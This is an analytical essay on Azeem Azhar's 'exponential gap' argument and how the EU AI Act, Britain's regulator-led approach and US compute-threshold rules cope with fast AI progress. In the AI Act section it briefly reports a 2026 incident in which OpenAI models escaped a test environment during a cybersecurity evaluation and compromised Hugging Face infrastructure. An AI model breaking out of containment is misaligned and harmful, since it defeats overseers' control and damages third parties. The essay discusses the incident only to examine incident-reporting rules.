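# Azeem Azhar on AI regulation in the EU, the UK and the US

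## Why Azhar thinks governments fall behind technology

Azeem Azhar is a British technology writer, entrepreneur and investor. He founded Exponential View, a newsletter and podcast about how new technologies change economies and societies, and he comments on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. The European Union passed a general AI law, the EU AI Act, in 2024, while Britain left AI mostly to existing regulators and the United States relied on executive action. Azhar's starting point is what he calls the exponential gap, the distance between fast-improving technologies and the slower institutions that must adapt to them.

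### Career and interests

Azhar began as a journalist at The Economist and The Guardian, and later held strategy and innovation roles at the BBC and Thomson Reuters. He founded PeerIndex, a data analytics company that he sold in 2014 or 2015 (biographies differ). He also sat on a non-executive board at Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, which gave him some direct experience of regulation.

In March 2019 the Ada Lovelace Institute (2019), a British research body that studies how data and AI affect people and society, announced that Azhar had joined its board. He said at the time that society needed to explore and understand the impact of AI on social, economic and cultural systems. The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report 2021* (2022) records that he left in 2021, though some biographies, including the OECD's *Azeem Azhar*, went on listing him as a member. He left before the British government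 published its white paper on AI in March 2023 and before the EU AI Act followed in 2024, so anything the institute has published about either is no guide to his views.

The Nuffield Foundation's *Azeem Azhar appointed to the board of Ada Lovelace Institute* describes Azhar as a senior adviser on AI at the consulting company Accenture and an adviser to the venture capital firm Kindred Capital and the technology ventures Onfido, Ocean Protocol and ReInfer. The OECD biography calls him an active investor in start-ups working on AI, remote work and climate change. The Org's *Azeem Azhar*, a third-party profile, puts the number of start-ups at more than 50 since 1999. According to SXSW London's festival biography, *Azeem Azhar*, he has also advised, consulted for or spoken to large companies such as Goldman Sachs and Salesforce. More recently, the World Economic Forum's *Azeem Azhar* lists fellowships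 at Stanford and Harvard Business School, and a second book in progress on the economy after AI.

These interests are a reason to look harder at some of Azhar's claims, though they do not refute any of them. An investor in young AI companies stands to gain when rules are light, and also when heavy rules fall only on the largest developers. Someone who advises companies on rapid change gets more business when those companies believe that change is rapid.

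### The exponential gap

Azhar set out the idea at length in a book published in autumn 2021 as *Exponential* in the UK and *The Exponential Age* in the US. In *Exponential Gap*, a talk about the book to software executives, he called it a political economy of technology and said it discussed the regulation of large technology companies mainly as an example. Readers are unlikely to find a plan for AI law in the book, which also appeared a year before ChatGPT.

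Azhar's argument starts with technologies he calls exponential, meaning that their performance for a given price improves by at least 10% a year for decades. Because the gains compound, even 10% a year multiplies performance about 2.6 times in ten years and 17 times in thirty. Azhar puts the improvement in computing at roughly 44% a year, which multiplies performance almost 40 times in a decade. He finds similar improvement in biology, renewable energy and 3D printing. Starting in 2010, for example, the price of lithium-ion battery packs fell by about 20% a year, from around $1,000 per kilowatt-hour to nearly $100.

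Azhar gave a fuller account of the causes in a talk in Cambridge on 10 May 2022, transcribed in the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Azeem Azhar* (2022). The most important cause is learning. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who was studying how engineers built aircraft, found that each doubling of the total number of units ever made cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage, a relationship now known as Wright's law. Azhar's example is the bread that people baked during the pandemic lockdowns, where the first loaf wastes flour and the eighth is much better. If the saving were 20% per doubling, the eighth unit, which comes after three doublings, would cost 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of what the first one cost. Lower costs attract more buyers, and the extra production brings the next doubling sooner.

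Standardisation and networks speed this up. Azhar recalls that developers of speech recognition in the early 1990s had to supply their own microphone and word processor, whereas a team today can rely on common interfaces for everything except the speech recognition. Networks of finance, trade and information enlarge markets and spread knowledge faster. He gives the example of an Irish school student with no programming experience who built a model that read cervical smear scans more accurately than a typical doctor, at least on a laboratory scale. The student used a technique that Stanford researchers had described only three years earlier.

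Azhar acknowledges that nothing guarantees the compounding will continue. He calls Moore's law, the observation that computers become about twice as powerful every couple of years, a "social fact", meaning that chipmakers and their suppliers coordinated to keep it true. In the talk to software executives, he said that the price of sequencing a human genome had stopped falling just below $1,000. He expected the fall to resume, but anyone who extends such a curve into the future has to show that its causes still operate.

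Institutions change more slowly than technology. Azhar uses the word "institutions" broadly, to cover tax authorities and legislatures but also habits and customs, such as whether teenagers may use their phones at dinner. Institutions are slow partly because they consist of groups of people, who take time to adjust, and partly by design, since people want them to be consistent and even somewhat rigid. Much of what governments now have to deal with is also so technical that non-experts struggle to take part. Azhar's history of the car gives a sense of the usual pace. The first motoring regulations came in the 1890s, American rules against jaywalking in the 1920s, and seatbelt rules only from the 1960s.

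The gap between technology and institutions then widens because technology improves exponentially while institutions improve linearly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI capability and institutions both start at 1. The capability doubles every year, institutions improve by 1 every year, and a legislature takes four years to pass a law.

| Year | Technology | Institutions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
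| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 11 |

The capability ends 16 times higher than when drafting began. A fifth year would add another 16, more than the previous four years combined. This is a particular worry with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The models on the market when a law takes effect may differ greatly from the ones its drafters had in mind.

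However, the result depends heavily on the rate of improvement. At the 10% minimum in Azhar's definition, a technology improves by only 46% in four years, which a reasonably well-drafted law could probably absorb. At computing's 44%, it improves by a factor of 4.3. In his talks, Azhar also draws both lines on one chart, although no unit measures both a technology and an institution. He supports the technology line with price data and the institution line mostly with examples. The chart makes the mismatch easy to grasp but can't show how large it is.

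### What Azhar wants institutions to do

An audience member at the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy asked Azhar whether to narrow the gap by slowing technology down or by helping institutions speed up. Azhar said that slowing technology would be hard, because nobody can take knowledge back once it is out and a country that banned a line of development would lose out to competitors. It would also miss out on large benefits. For example, computing and renewables have helped cut the carbon intensity of the British economy. But Azhar rejects the view that technology follows a fixed course. He thinks people can steer its direction through their values and public argument, even if they cannot do much about its speed. One of his examples was arguing that Amazon workers should be allowed to unionise.

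Azhar offers three principles for designing institutions. Flexibility means assuming that conditions may change. Resilience means being able to withstand bad surprises, and Azhar thinks people have neglected it for 40 years in favour of efficiency. He puts the most weight on commonality, meaning collective approaches that give people a part in deciding what an institution is for. He thinks this participation makes an institution legitimate and responsive.

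Azhar praised regulators in areas like banking for creating sandboxes, in which companies try out new products while the regulator learns about the risks. He doubted that a Chinese alternative, letting experiments run and then quickly clamping down on the ones the authorities dislike, would work in a democracy. He also suggested a badge of approval for sellers of internet-connected devices who commit to providing security updates. He wanted institutions to rely more on principles, because non-experts can understand a principle even when they cannot follow the technical mechanism.

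A government can fall behind by obstructing something useful with outdated rules, as well as by failing to restrain something harmful. Azhar said that residents and farmers with solar panels in Cornwall had formed a local electricity market but ran into rules designed for a national one. He counts this as an exponential gap too.

The Cambridge talk mostly leaves out who would do the regulating. A broad principle, such as a duty to make a system safe, constrains a company only if somebody in government can judge whether the system meets it. That takes regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, skills, money, information and legal powers a government needs to make and enforce rules. Sandboxes also take capacity, and they bring officials into regular contact with the companies they supervise. This can increase the risk of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the firms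 they are meant to govern. Flexible rules may therefore need a more expert and more independent regulator than detailed rules do.

### The objection from slow diffusion

Governments may not be short of time, even if everything Azhar says about the pace of technology is right. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI", Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (November 2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This matters because most laws deal with effects. Suppose the capability in the illustration rises 16-fold in four years, while the share of employers who rely on it goes from 10% to 20%. A labour regulator's problem has then roughly doubled, and four years may be long enough to deal with it.

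Azhar does have evidence on how fast technologies spread. He showed the software executives how long various products took to get from 10% of American households to 75%, and recent ones did it much faster than the telephone, electric power or the car. Television was the one older technology that spread rapidly, which he says was because homes already had electricity when it arrived. Similarly, TikTok could grow quickly because people already had smartphones. The same reasoning applies to AI services that people reach through devices they already own.

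Household adoption is only part of how a technology spreads, though, and Azhar's own history of earlier technologies fits this objection. Inventors developed the internal combustion engine, the telephone and practical electricity between the 1870s and the 1890s. The part of north-west London where Azhar lives was still farmland in 1896, and took another 30 to 35 years to become a suburb with cars and telephones. He may expect AI to go through at least some of this delay. In Cognitive Revolution's *Looking Up The AI Exponential with Azeem Azhar*, a summary of a February 2024 podcast interview, the host Nathan Labenz reports, without quoting Azhar, that he agreed with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) would probably come before long but matter less at first than most people imagine. The timestamps show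 that the conversation went on to governance and to the roles of government and academia, but Labenz's summary attributes no specific proposal to Azhar on either.

Azhar's argument can still hold despite the objection if some serious harms do not depend on wide adoption. His remarks on conflict suggest that attacks are one such harm. He argued in Cambridge that drones and cybercrime make attacks cheaper, and that every device connected to the internet gives an attacker another way in. A criminal group with a capable model can do a lot of damage while most businesses are still running trials. For such harms, the growth of capability is a better guide than the rate of adoption to how much time a government has.

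The argument can also hold if institutions change even more slowly than AI spreads. This seems quite plausible. If retraining staff and rewriting procedures slow the use of AI in companies, they will also slow a regulator that has to hire engineers and revise its guidance. Slow diffusion gives governments extra time, which helps only if they use it to prepare.

The two sides are closer on remedies than the objection suggests. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also urge institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They differ from Azhar mainly over how much time governments have, which probably varies by problem. A law that takes four years to pass is likely to come too late for the first cyberattacks that a new frontier model makes possible. Governments have longer to act on AI in hiring, lending or medicine, where organisations tend to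 adopt new tools slowly and regulators often already have relevant powers. In those fields, the choice is between writing a new general law and equipping existing agencies.

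## A general AI law or existing regulators: the EU and Britain

The European Union wrote a new general law on AI, while Britain left AI to its existing regulators. Supporters of the EU's choice want companies to know their duties before they sell a product, with heavier duties for products that could do more harm. People then get some protection before anything goes wrong, and a company faces one set of rules across 27 countries. The British government argued that nobody can predict how people will use AI. A medicines or banking regulator that understands its field can apply a few shared principles, and it can revise its guidance faster than a parliament can amend a law.

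Azhar's main concern is speed, and Britain's approach is, in theory, faster. But both systems need officials who understand the technology well enough to apply the rules.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, negotiators reached a provisional deal on 8 December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024. It sorts AI mostly by use. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #29*, a newsletter issue about the deal, gives social credit scoring and individualised predictive policing as examples of banned uses, and hiring and credit pricing as examples of high-risk ones. Some other products carry lighter duties. For example, a chatbot's provider must make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Most remaining software faces no new duties.

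Most of the obligations apply to high-risk systems. According to Verfassungsblog (2024), a blog on constitutional law, their providers have to identify and address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, manage their data properly and keep logs of what the system does. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, has to look for ways the software could treat some groups unfairly, check the training data for the same problem, and keep records that help an investigator reconstruct what happened. The blog called it disappointing that the final text included exceptions to the high-risk category, which could let some dangerous systems escape these obligations.

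The original proposal contained little about general-purpose models, since it came more than a year and a half before ChatGPT. Lawmakers added duties for them during the negotiations. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by training compute, must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a new body inside the Commission. Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the Commission's draft, later complained that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* cites his remark in its case against the Act.

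This is a fairly clear case of the exponential gap. If computing improves by 44% a year, as Azhar estimates, performance for a given price more than tripled between the proposal and the law, and the drafters had to add to their categories halfway through. But the rules for hiring software did not go out of date in the same way, because unfair hiring is much the same problem whichever model ranks the candidates. The Commission can also amend parts of the Act through secondary legislation, so there will never be a final text, as Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who worked on it, noted in Bird & Bird's *AI Act in progress*. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the law as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. They think it may ease the worry that regulators always lag behind, but doubt that it settles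 whether authorities can enforce the rules or keep them current.

An incident in July 2026 offers some early evidence. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed this to the AI Office as well as to the public, and contrasts the Act with American state laws that may be poorly equipped for such events. The article's full title ends with "If We're Lucky", which suggests that the mandate has limits. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A company that stops an escaped model before it does such harm may therefore not have to report anything, even though a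 regulator would want to know about the escape.

The timetable has also slipped. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, but most of the high-risk duties were not due until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay them to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Parliament adopted the delay in June 2026 as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI. If the December 2027 date holds, the main duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the AI Act was proposed, long enough for an 11-fold improvement at Azhar's rate.

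Some critics say the retreat does too little, and others say it goes too far. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes mostly cosmetic, arguing that the Act still overregulates high-risk systems and that Brussels has only given itself more time. Csernatoni's *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025) had warned that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility in setting norms. The delay especially weakens the argument from certainty, because some companies had already spent money to be ready for August 2026 when the date moved. Job applicants are also still waiting for the Act's protection.

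The Act's supporters also hoped that other countries would copy it. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) contrasts this hope with the more modest view that the Act is one approach among several and governments learn from each other's results. Britain is an obvious comparison.

### Britain's existing regulators

The British government published its white paper on 29 March 2023 and called its policy a pro-innovation approach. Nuthi (2023), in *An Overview of the UK's New Approach to AI*, describes a framework with rules proportionate to the risks in each sector and a sandbox in which regulators and companies could learn how the rules affect new products. Regulators were to apply five principles, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to contest a decision. The principles had no legal force of their own, so Parliament did not have to pass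 a law.

The white paper rejected a new AI regulator because it "would introduce complexity and confusion" and would probably conflict with the work of existing expert regulators, according to a passage reproduced on the University of Bristol's law research blog. Florian Ostmann of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, told a UK Parliament committee that he read the white paper as contrasting existing regulators with something new, not sector regulators with cross-sector rules. Britain already has regulators that work across sectors, such as the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law.

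In Britain, for example, the maker of software that ranks job applicants has no AI-specific duties. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in hiring, and data protection law limits what an employer can do with applicants' information. A rejected applicant can go to an employment tribunal, but has to suspect discrimination first, which is hard when nobody explains the ranking. No regulator deals mainly with recruitment. The British approach suits medical devices much better, because the medicines regulator already decides what manufacturers may sell and can add guidance on AI within its existing powers.

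Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, saw promise in rules that fit their context, but worried that the government's growing emphasis on innovation would weaken the checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, whose board Azhar had left two years earlier, made the most detailed case against the policy in *Regulating AI in the UK*, published in July 2023. It judged the government's plan by its coverage, capability and urgency. It found that large areas, including recruitment, education and policing, had no regulator or only partial oversight. It argued that regulators lacked the money and powers to apply the principles, and thought the timetable too slow given how fast companies were building general-purpose models into everyday products. Its 18 recommendations included a legal duty on regulators to take account of the principles, more funding, an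 AI ombudsman for people harmed by AI, and mandatory reporting by developers of large models.

The government published its response to the white paper consultation in February 2024. According to PoliticsHome, it kept its approach but accepted that Britain and other countries would eventually need binding measures. It also allocated £100 million of existing funding to support AI regulation, with £10 million to build regulators' capability and nearly £90 million for nine new research hubs. If ten regulators shared the £10 million equally, each could hire about ten specialists at £100,000 for one year. That would help a small regulator get started, but it is not much for an agency that oversees a whole industry.

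In 2024 Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, credited ministers with strengthening a policy that had started out light-touch. The institute has since argued that Britain can keep its existing arrangements, including data protection and equality law, if regulators get new powers, more resources and a basis in statute. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a joint position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, also supports the sector-based approach but asks for significantly more funding, expertise and powers. By this point few of the critics were asking Britain to copy the EU. They mostly argued that existing regulators could not do the job without new law and a lot more money, and they seem right.

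### Azhar's remarks on Europe and Britain

Azhar is not known to have commented on the AI Act by name, the 2023 white paper or the Bletchley Park summit, though he may have done so in the paywalled part of his newsletter. His clearest remark about European regulation is an aside from March 2026. After the US government took action against the AI company Anthropic, he wrote in Exponential View (2026) that the United States had become the world's most aggressive regulator of AI, and added that "Poor Europe is losing even this ignominious title."

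He clearly does not think the title is something to be proud of. But he did not say which European rules he objects to, or whether he would repeal, delay or simplify them. The same issue includes a complaint that American surveillance and defence procurement laws come from "a different technological era" and treat software as a passive tool. That complaint is at least as strong an argument against leaving old laws alone as it is against passing a detailed new one.

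Azhar also argued there that a shortage of computing power would slow the disruption from AI and give people more time to adapt. His hunch was that protests against data centres would slow it further. This view is closer to that of people who expect AI to spread slowly, and it implies that a slow legislature would do less harm than his chart of the exponential gap suggests.

In Cambridge in 2022, Azhar praised principles and sandboxes, and both appeared in Britain's white paper ten months later. But he was talking about institutions in general, and praising those tools does not mean he supports a policy that gave regulators no new powers.

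### The Bletchley Park summit

Sector regulators deal with AI where people use it, such as in a hospital or a bank. None of them was clearly responsible for the company that trains a general-purpose model, which hospitals and banks may both use. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 led people to doubt that governing AI at the point of use would be enough. Rishi Sunak's government responded by founding a taskforce on advanced models and hosting the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

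The countries attending, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised cooperation on identifying the risks. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* lists two more concrete results: an agreement that developers would submit models for governments to test, and a permanent AI Safety Institute in Britain. *On the UK Summit*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also mentions promises of further summits in South Korea and France. Mowshowitz was most pleased that the biggest laboratories had published safety policies, which outsiders could now compare and criticise.

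Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also said in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the event had moved the world forward on AI safety. However, neither the declaration nor the testing agreement created a legal duty, so a developer that declined to hand over its next model would have faced some embarrassment for breaking a promise but no legal penalty.

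### Building expertise inside government

Governments hire people who understand frontier models, run their own tests on the models, and rely on the laboratories to explain them. How much they rely on each method matters because an official who cannot check a company's claims has to either trust them or ignore them.

Britain started with hiring. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took charge of the taskforce in June 2023, with £100 million of initial funding. Azhar had earlier interviewed him and his fellow investor Nathan Benaich in the podcast episode *The AI Revolution is Just Beginning*, asking about new AI investments and how to keep the technology safe. The episode's published description reports no opinion of Azhar's own. Hogarth later said, as quoted in *On the UK Summit*, that his team had gone from one frontier AI researcher to 150 years of combined experience. This is impressive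 for a few months' work in a civil service, although combined experience is an odd measure, since ten people with 15 years each and 30 people with five years each have the same total.

The taskforce's money did not go to the regulators who were supposed to carry out the white paper. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, argued in 2023 that funding and practical power were moving outside the existing regulatory system, while under-resourced regulators still had to write the guidance. A few dozen specialists can do more together in a central team than one or two can in each agency, but their knowledge helps a hiring or lending regulator only if somebody passes it on.

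When the EU set up its AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including technical experts, lawyers, economists and policy specialists. That figure and the British £100 million measure different things at different dates, so they don't show which government has more expertise. The AI Office also has a law to enforce, which the British institute does not. Zenner warned in 2024 that industry, certification bodies and public institutions all needed more AI experts, and that the lack of people and money could make the Act fail. He also regretted that companies would have to deal with a complicated set of authorities instead of a single contact point.

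Testing inside government gives officials their own evidence. In November 2024 the British institute and its American counterpart published tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had let them examine before its release. The AI Act instead lets the Commission demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, access to the model itself. A government would want both a legal right of access and people able to use it. Britain built a strong technical team that depends on companies' consent, while the EU gave itself the right first and then had to find the people.

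Relying on laboratories is the cheapest option and carries the most obvious danger. Peta Masters, a computer scientist, argued in King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* that leading developers benefit from mystifying non-specialists, because they can keep control of future decisions by exaggerating both what their products do and how dangerous they are. Some reliance is unavoidable because only the companies can see what happens inside them. The institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that companies were already using AI to develop new models. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* that part of its evidence was OpenAI's own estimate that its research agents' usage in September was worth roughly twice what it paid its researchers,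 excluding equity. The institute had to take that figure from the company, although it is one of the best-staffed government teams in the field.

### British policy at the end of 2026

The Labour government that took office in 2024 promised to put requirements on the developers of the most powerful models. As of October 2026, British law still had "nothing framed specifically at frontier models", according to John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS quoted in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not introduce a bill for the sake of it. He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses humans, because the country lacked the data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model.

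Both parts of this argument are weak. Buyers said Narayan was overstating the law, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners rather than facing a ban on training. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI but abandoned its claim over training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The government is trying to fix the shortage of data centres. It estimates that capacity was 1.6 gigawatts in autumn 2024 and will reach between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030. In any case, British people can use, and be harmed by, models trained elsewhere.

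The institute's letter, dated 29 November, made the position harder to defend. Its leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will work on more capable systems. The next day, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

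Burnham's answer was mainly international. He said nations must agree that humans always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), and he plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) says the compact would include human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, and that the government also plans cybersecurity reviews and legislation at home. Narayan's reluctance suggests a dedicated AI bill is not a priority, although Breese had reported in October that pressure on the government to legislate for frontier AI was building.

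There is a reasonable argument for seeking international agreement first, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and a British law that differed from everyone else's might persuade some of them to release their models in Britain late or not at all. But the EU's law applies to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, and OpenAI reported its July incident to Brussels. Britain is a smaller market with less leverage, though it could probably require incident reports and access for testing without waiting for the G20. *From Turing to Tomorrow* proposes a similar approach, with a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI development. This would keep much of the adaptability that Britain wanted in 2023 and give its experts legal powers.

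Waiting also makes British policy depend on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) presents the G20 presidency as a chance for Britain to lead on global guardrails, but says that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

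## US executive action, limits based on computing power, and the risk of capture

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of very large models to report to the government, and it identified those models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Azhar discussed this approach in February 2024 in *AI hype; controlling compute; digital dialectic; a micro-dose of complexity*, issue 461 of Exponential View. The discussion is only a few paragraphs long, but it is his fullest known statement on how to regulate frontier models. He thought compute was practical to regulate, and he warned that central control of it carried risks.

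### Why compute is easier to control

Azhar starts from two bottlenecks in building large language models, computation and data. Data is intangible and scattered, so governments struggle to control it. Computation needs advanced chips, whose complicated supply chain relies on companies such as ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-printing machines. A government can therefore regulate the most advanced models by regulating the hardware.

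*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* by Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), the paper he was discussing, makes the case in more detail. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, for example, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded an algorithm can copy it. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, and one company makes the large majority of the most advanced ones. Governments could use these features to see who is building what, steer compute towards beneficial projects, or stop a developer who breaks the rules.

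The paper is more cautious than Azhar's summary of it. He reported that it considers compute an "ideal target" for regulation, but it calls compute governance "a double-edged sword", recommends no specific policy, and says its authors disagree about which measures would be desirable. Azhar himself warned that central control could raise the stakes for corporate capture, misdirect innovation, hamper economic development and encourage surveillance. Most of these warnings also appear in the paper's chapter on limitations. Azhar left out algorithms, which the paper names as a third technical input. They matter because better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

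Azhar's other example was the American limits on chip exports to China, which he described as enforcement in action. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors reached China in the three months after President Trump tightened those limits. Chips are easier to control than data, but smugglers can still move them. A reporting duty at home should be easier to enforce, since a data centre big enough to train a frontier model is hard to move abroad.

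### What the order required

Azhar wrote that the order "mandates oversight" of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which overstates it, because the main duty was to report. A developer training such a model, or planning to, had to notify the government and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Models trained mainly on biological sequences might help someone design a weapon, so their threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Companies with very large computing clusters also had to report them.

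The order did not require developers to apply for a licence, and its reporting rules gave officials no power to stop a training run or block a release. Sastry and colleagues treat licensing as a separate and more controversial idea. The reports would still have been useful because, before the order, the government typically learned of a new advanced model when the company announced it publicly.

Azhar also wrote that Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, had nearly reached the threshold. Google has not published the model's training compute. Sastry and colleagues, writing the same month, knew of no public model above the threshold, and outside estimates for Gemini Ultra are around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, or half the threshold. But the compute used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, and at that rate models would go from half the threshold to the threshold in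 about six months. Azhar's claim is therefore fair if he meant it as a forecast.

Outsiders usually make such estimates by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 comes from counting operations. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which is close to the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, the sum is:

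6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, beyond which the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and requires its developer to do extra testing and report incidents. The same model reaches only 36% of the American threshold, so its developer would have had nothing to report under the general rule. Reaching the American threshold would take 2.8 times as much compute, or roughly nine months of growth in compute at the rate of the time.

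The EU's presumption is also more flexible. A developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. This corrects some of the mistakes that come from relying on a single number, but only if the Commission has people who can judge the arguments.

### How capture could happen

Azhar thought capture was a risk even in well-governed societies, but he did not explain how it would happen. The most familiar route is through fixed compliance costs. If complying with a rule costs every company $5 million a year, a start-up that spends $20 million a year would lose a quarter of its budget, while a laboratory that spends $1 billion would lose 0.5%. The large laboratory may welcome the rule because it hurts smaller competitors more.

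Companies can also capture a regulator that depends on their expertise. A regulator with few engineers has to ask the laboratories which capabilities are dangerous and which tests are feasible, and the laboratories will tend to give answers that suit them. The paper that Azhar discussed shows how hard this is to avoid, since five of its 19 authors, including the first, gave OpenAI as an affiliation. Azhar mentioned that two other authors, Adrian Weller and Diane Coyle, read his newsletter, but did not mention OpenAI. The link hardly discredits the paper, which warns that companies may attempt capture.

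A government can also turn AI laboratories' published safety policies into a legal standard. Those laboratories would comply from the first day, while a competitor with a different method would have to change. The standard may also improve only as fast as the laboratories want. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that the US government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic showed that industry had persuaded the government to regulate in line with industry's own expertise.

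The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small developers, which answers the worry about fixed costs quite well. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a run of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $100 million, but their assumptions imply about $520 million. An H100 with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, running at 30% utilisation, would need about 94 million hours, and they assume a rent of $5.60 an hour. The $5 million of compliance costs would then be about 1% of the cost of the run, and no university or ordinary start-up would have to pay them.

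But a high threshold doesn't address the problems of expertise or copied standards, and it may make both worse. A regulator that supervises only five companies can learn only from those five, and its staff may hope to work for one of them later.

Leaving compute unregulated does not protect against capture, because companies can also capture policy by preventing regulation, a risk Azhar's warning does not cover. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. According to the AI Now Institute, large parts of the tech industry fought it as hard as they could, and the governor vetoed it. If such rules mainly protected large laboratories, those laboratories would probably support them more. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, and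 the experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) go further in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and call the companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

A compute threshold works only if the models above it are more dangerous than the ones below. Sastry and colleagues give examples where this does not hold. AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins with fewer than 10²³ operations of training. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

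Rising efficiency is a more general problem for these limits. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, far below the American threshold and only slightly above the European one.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

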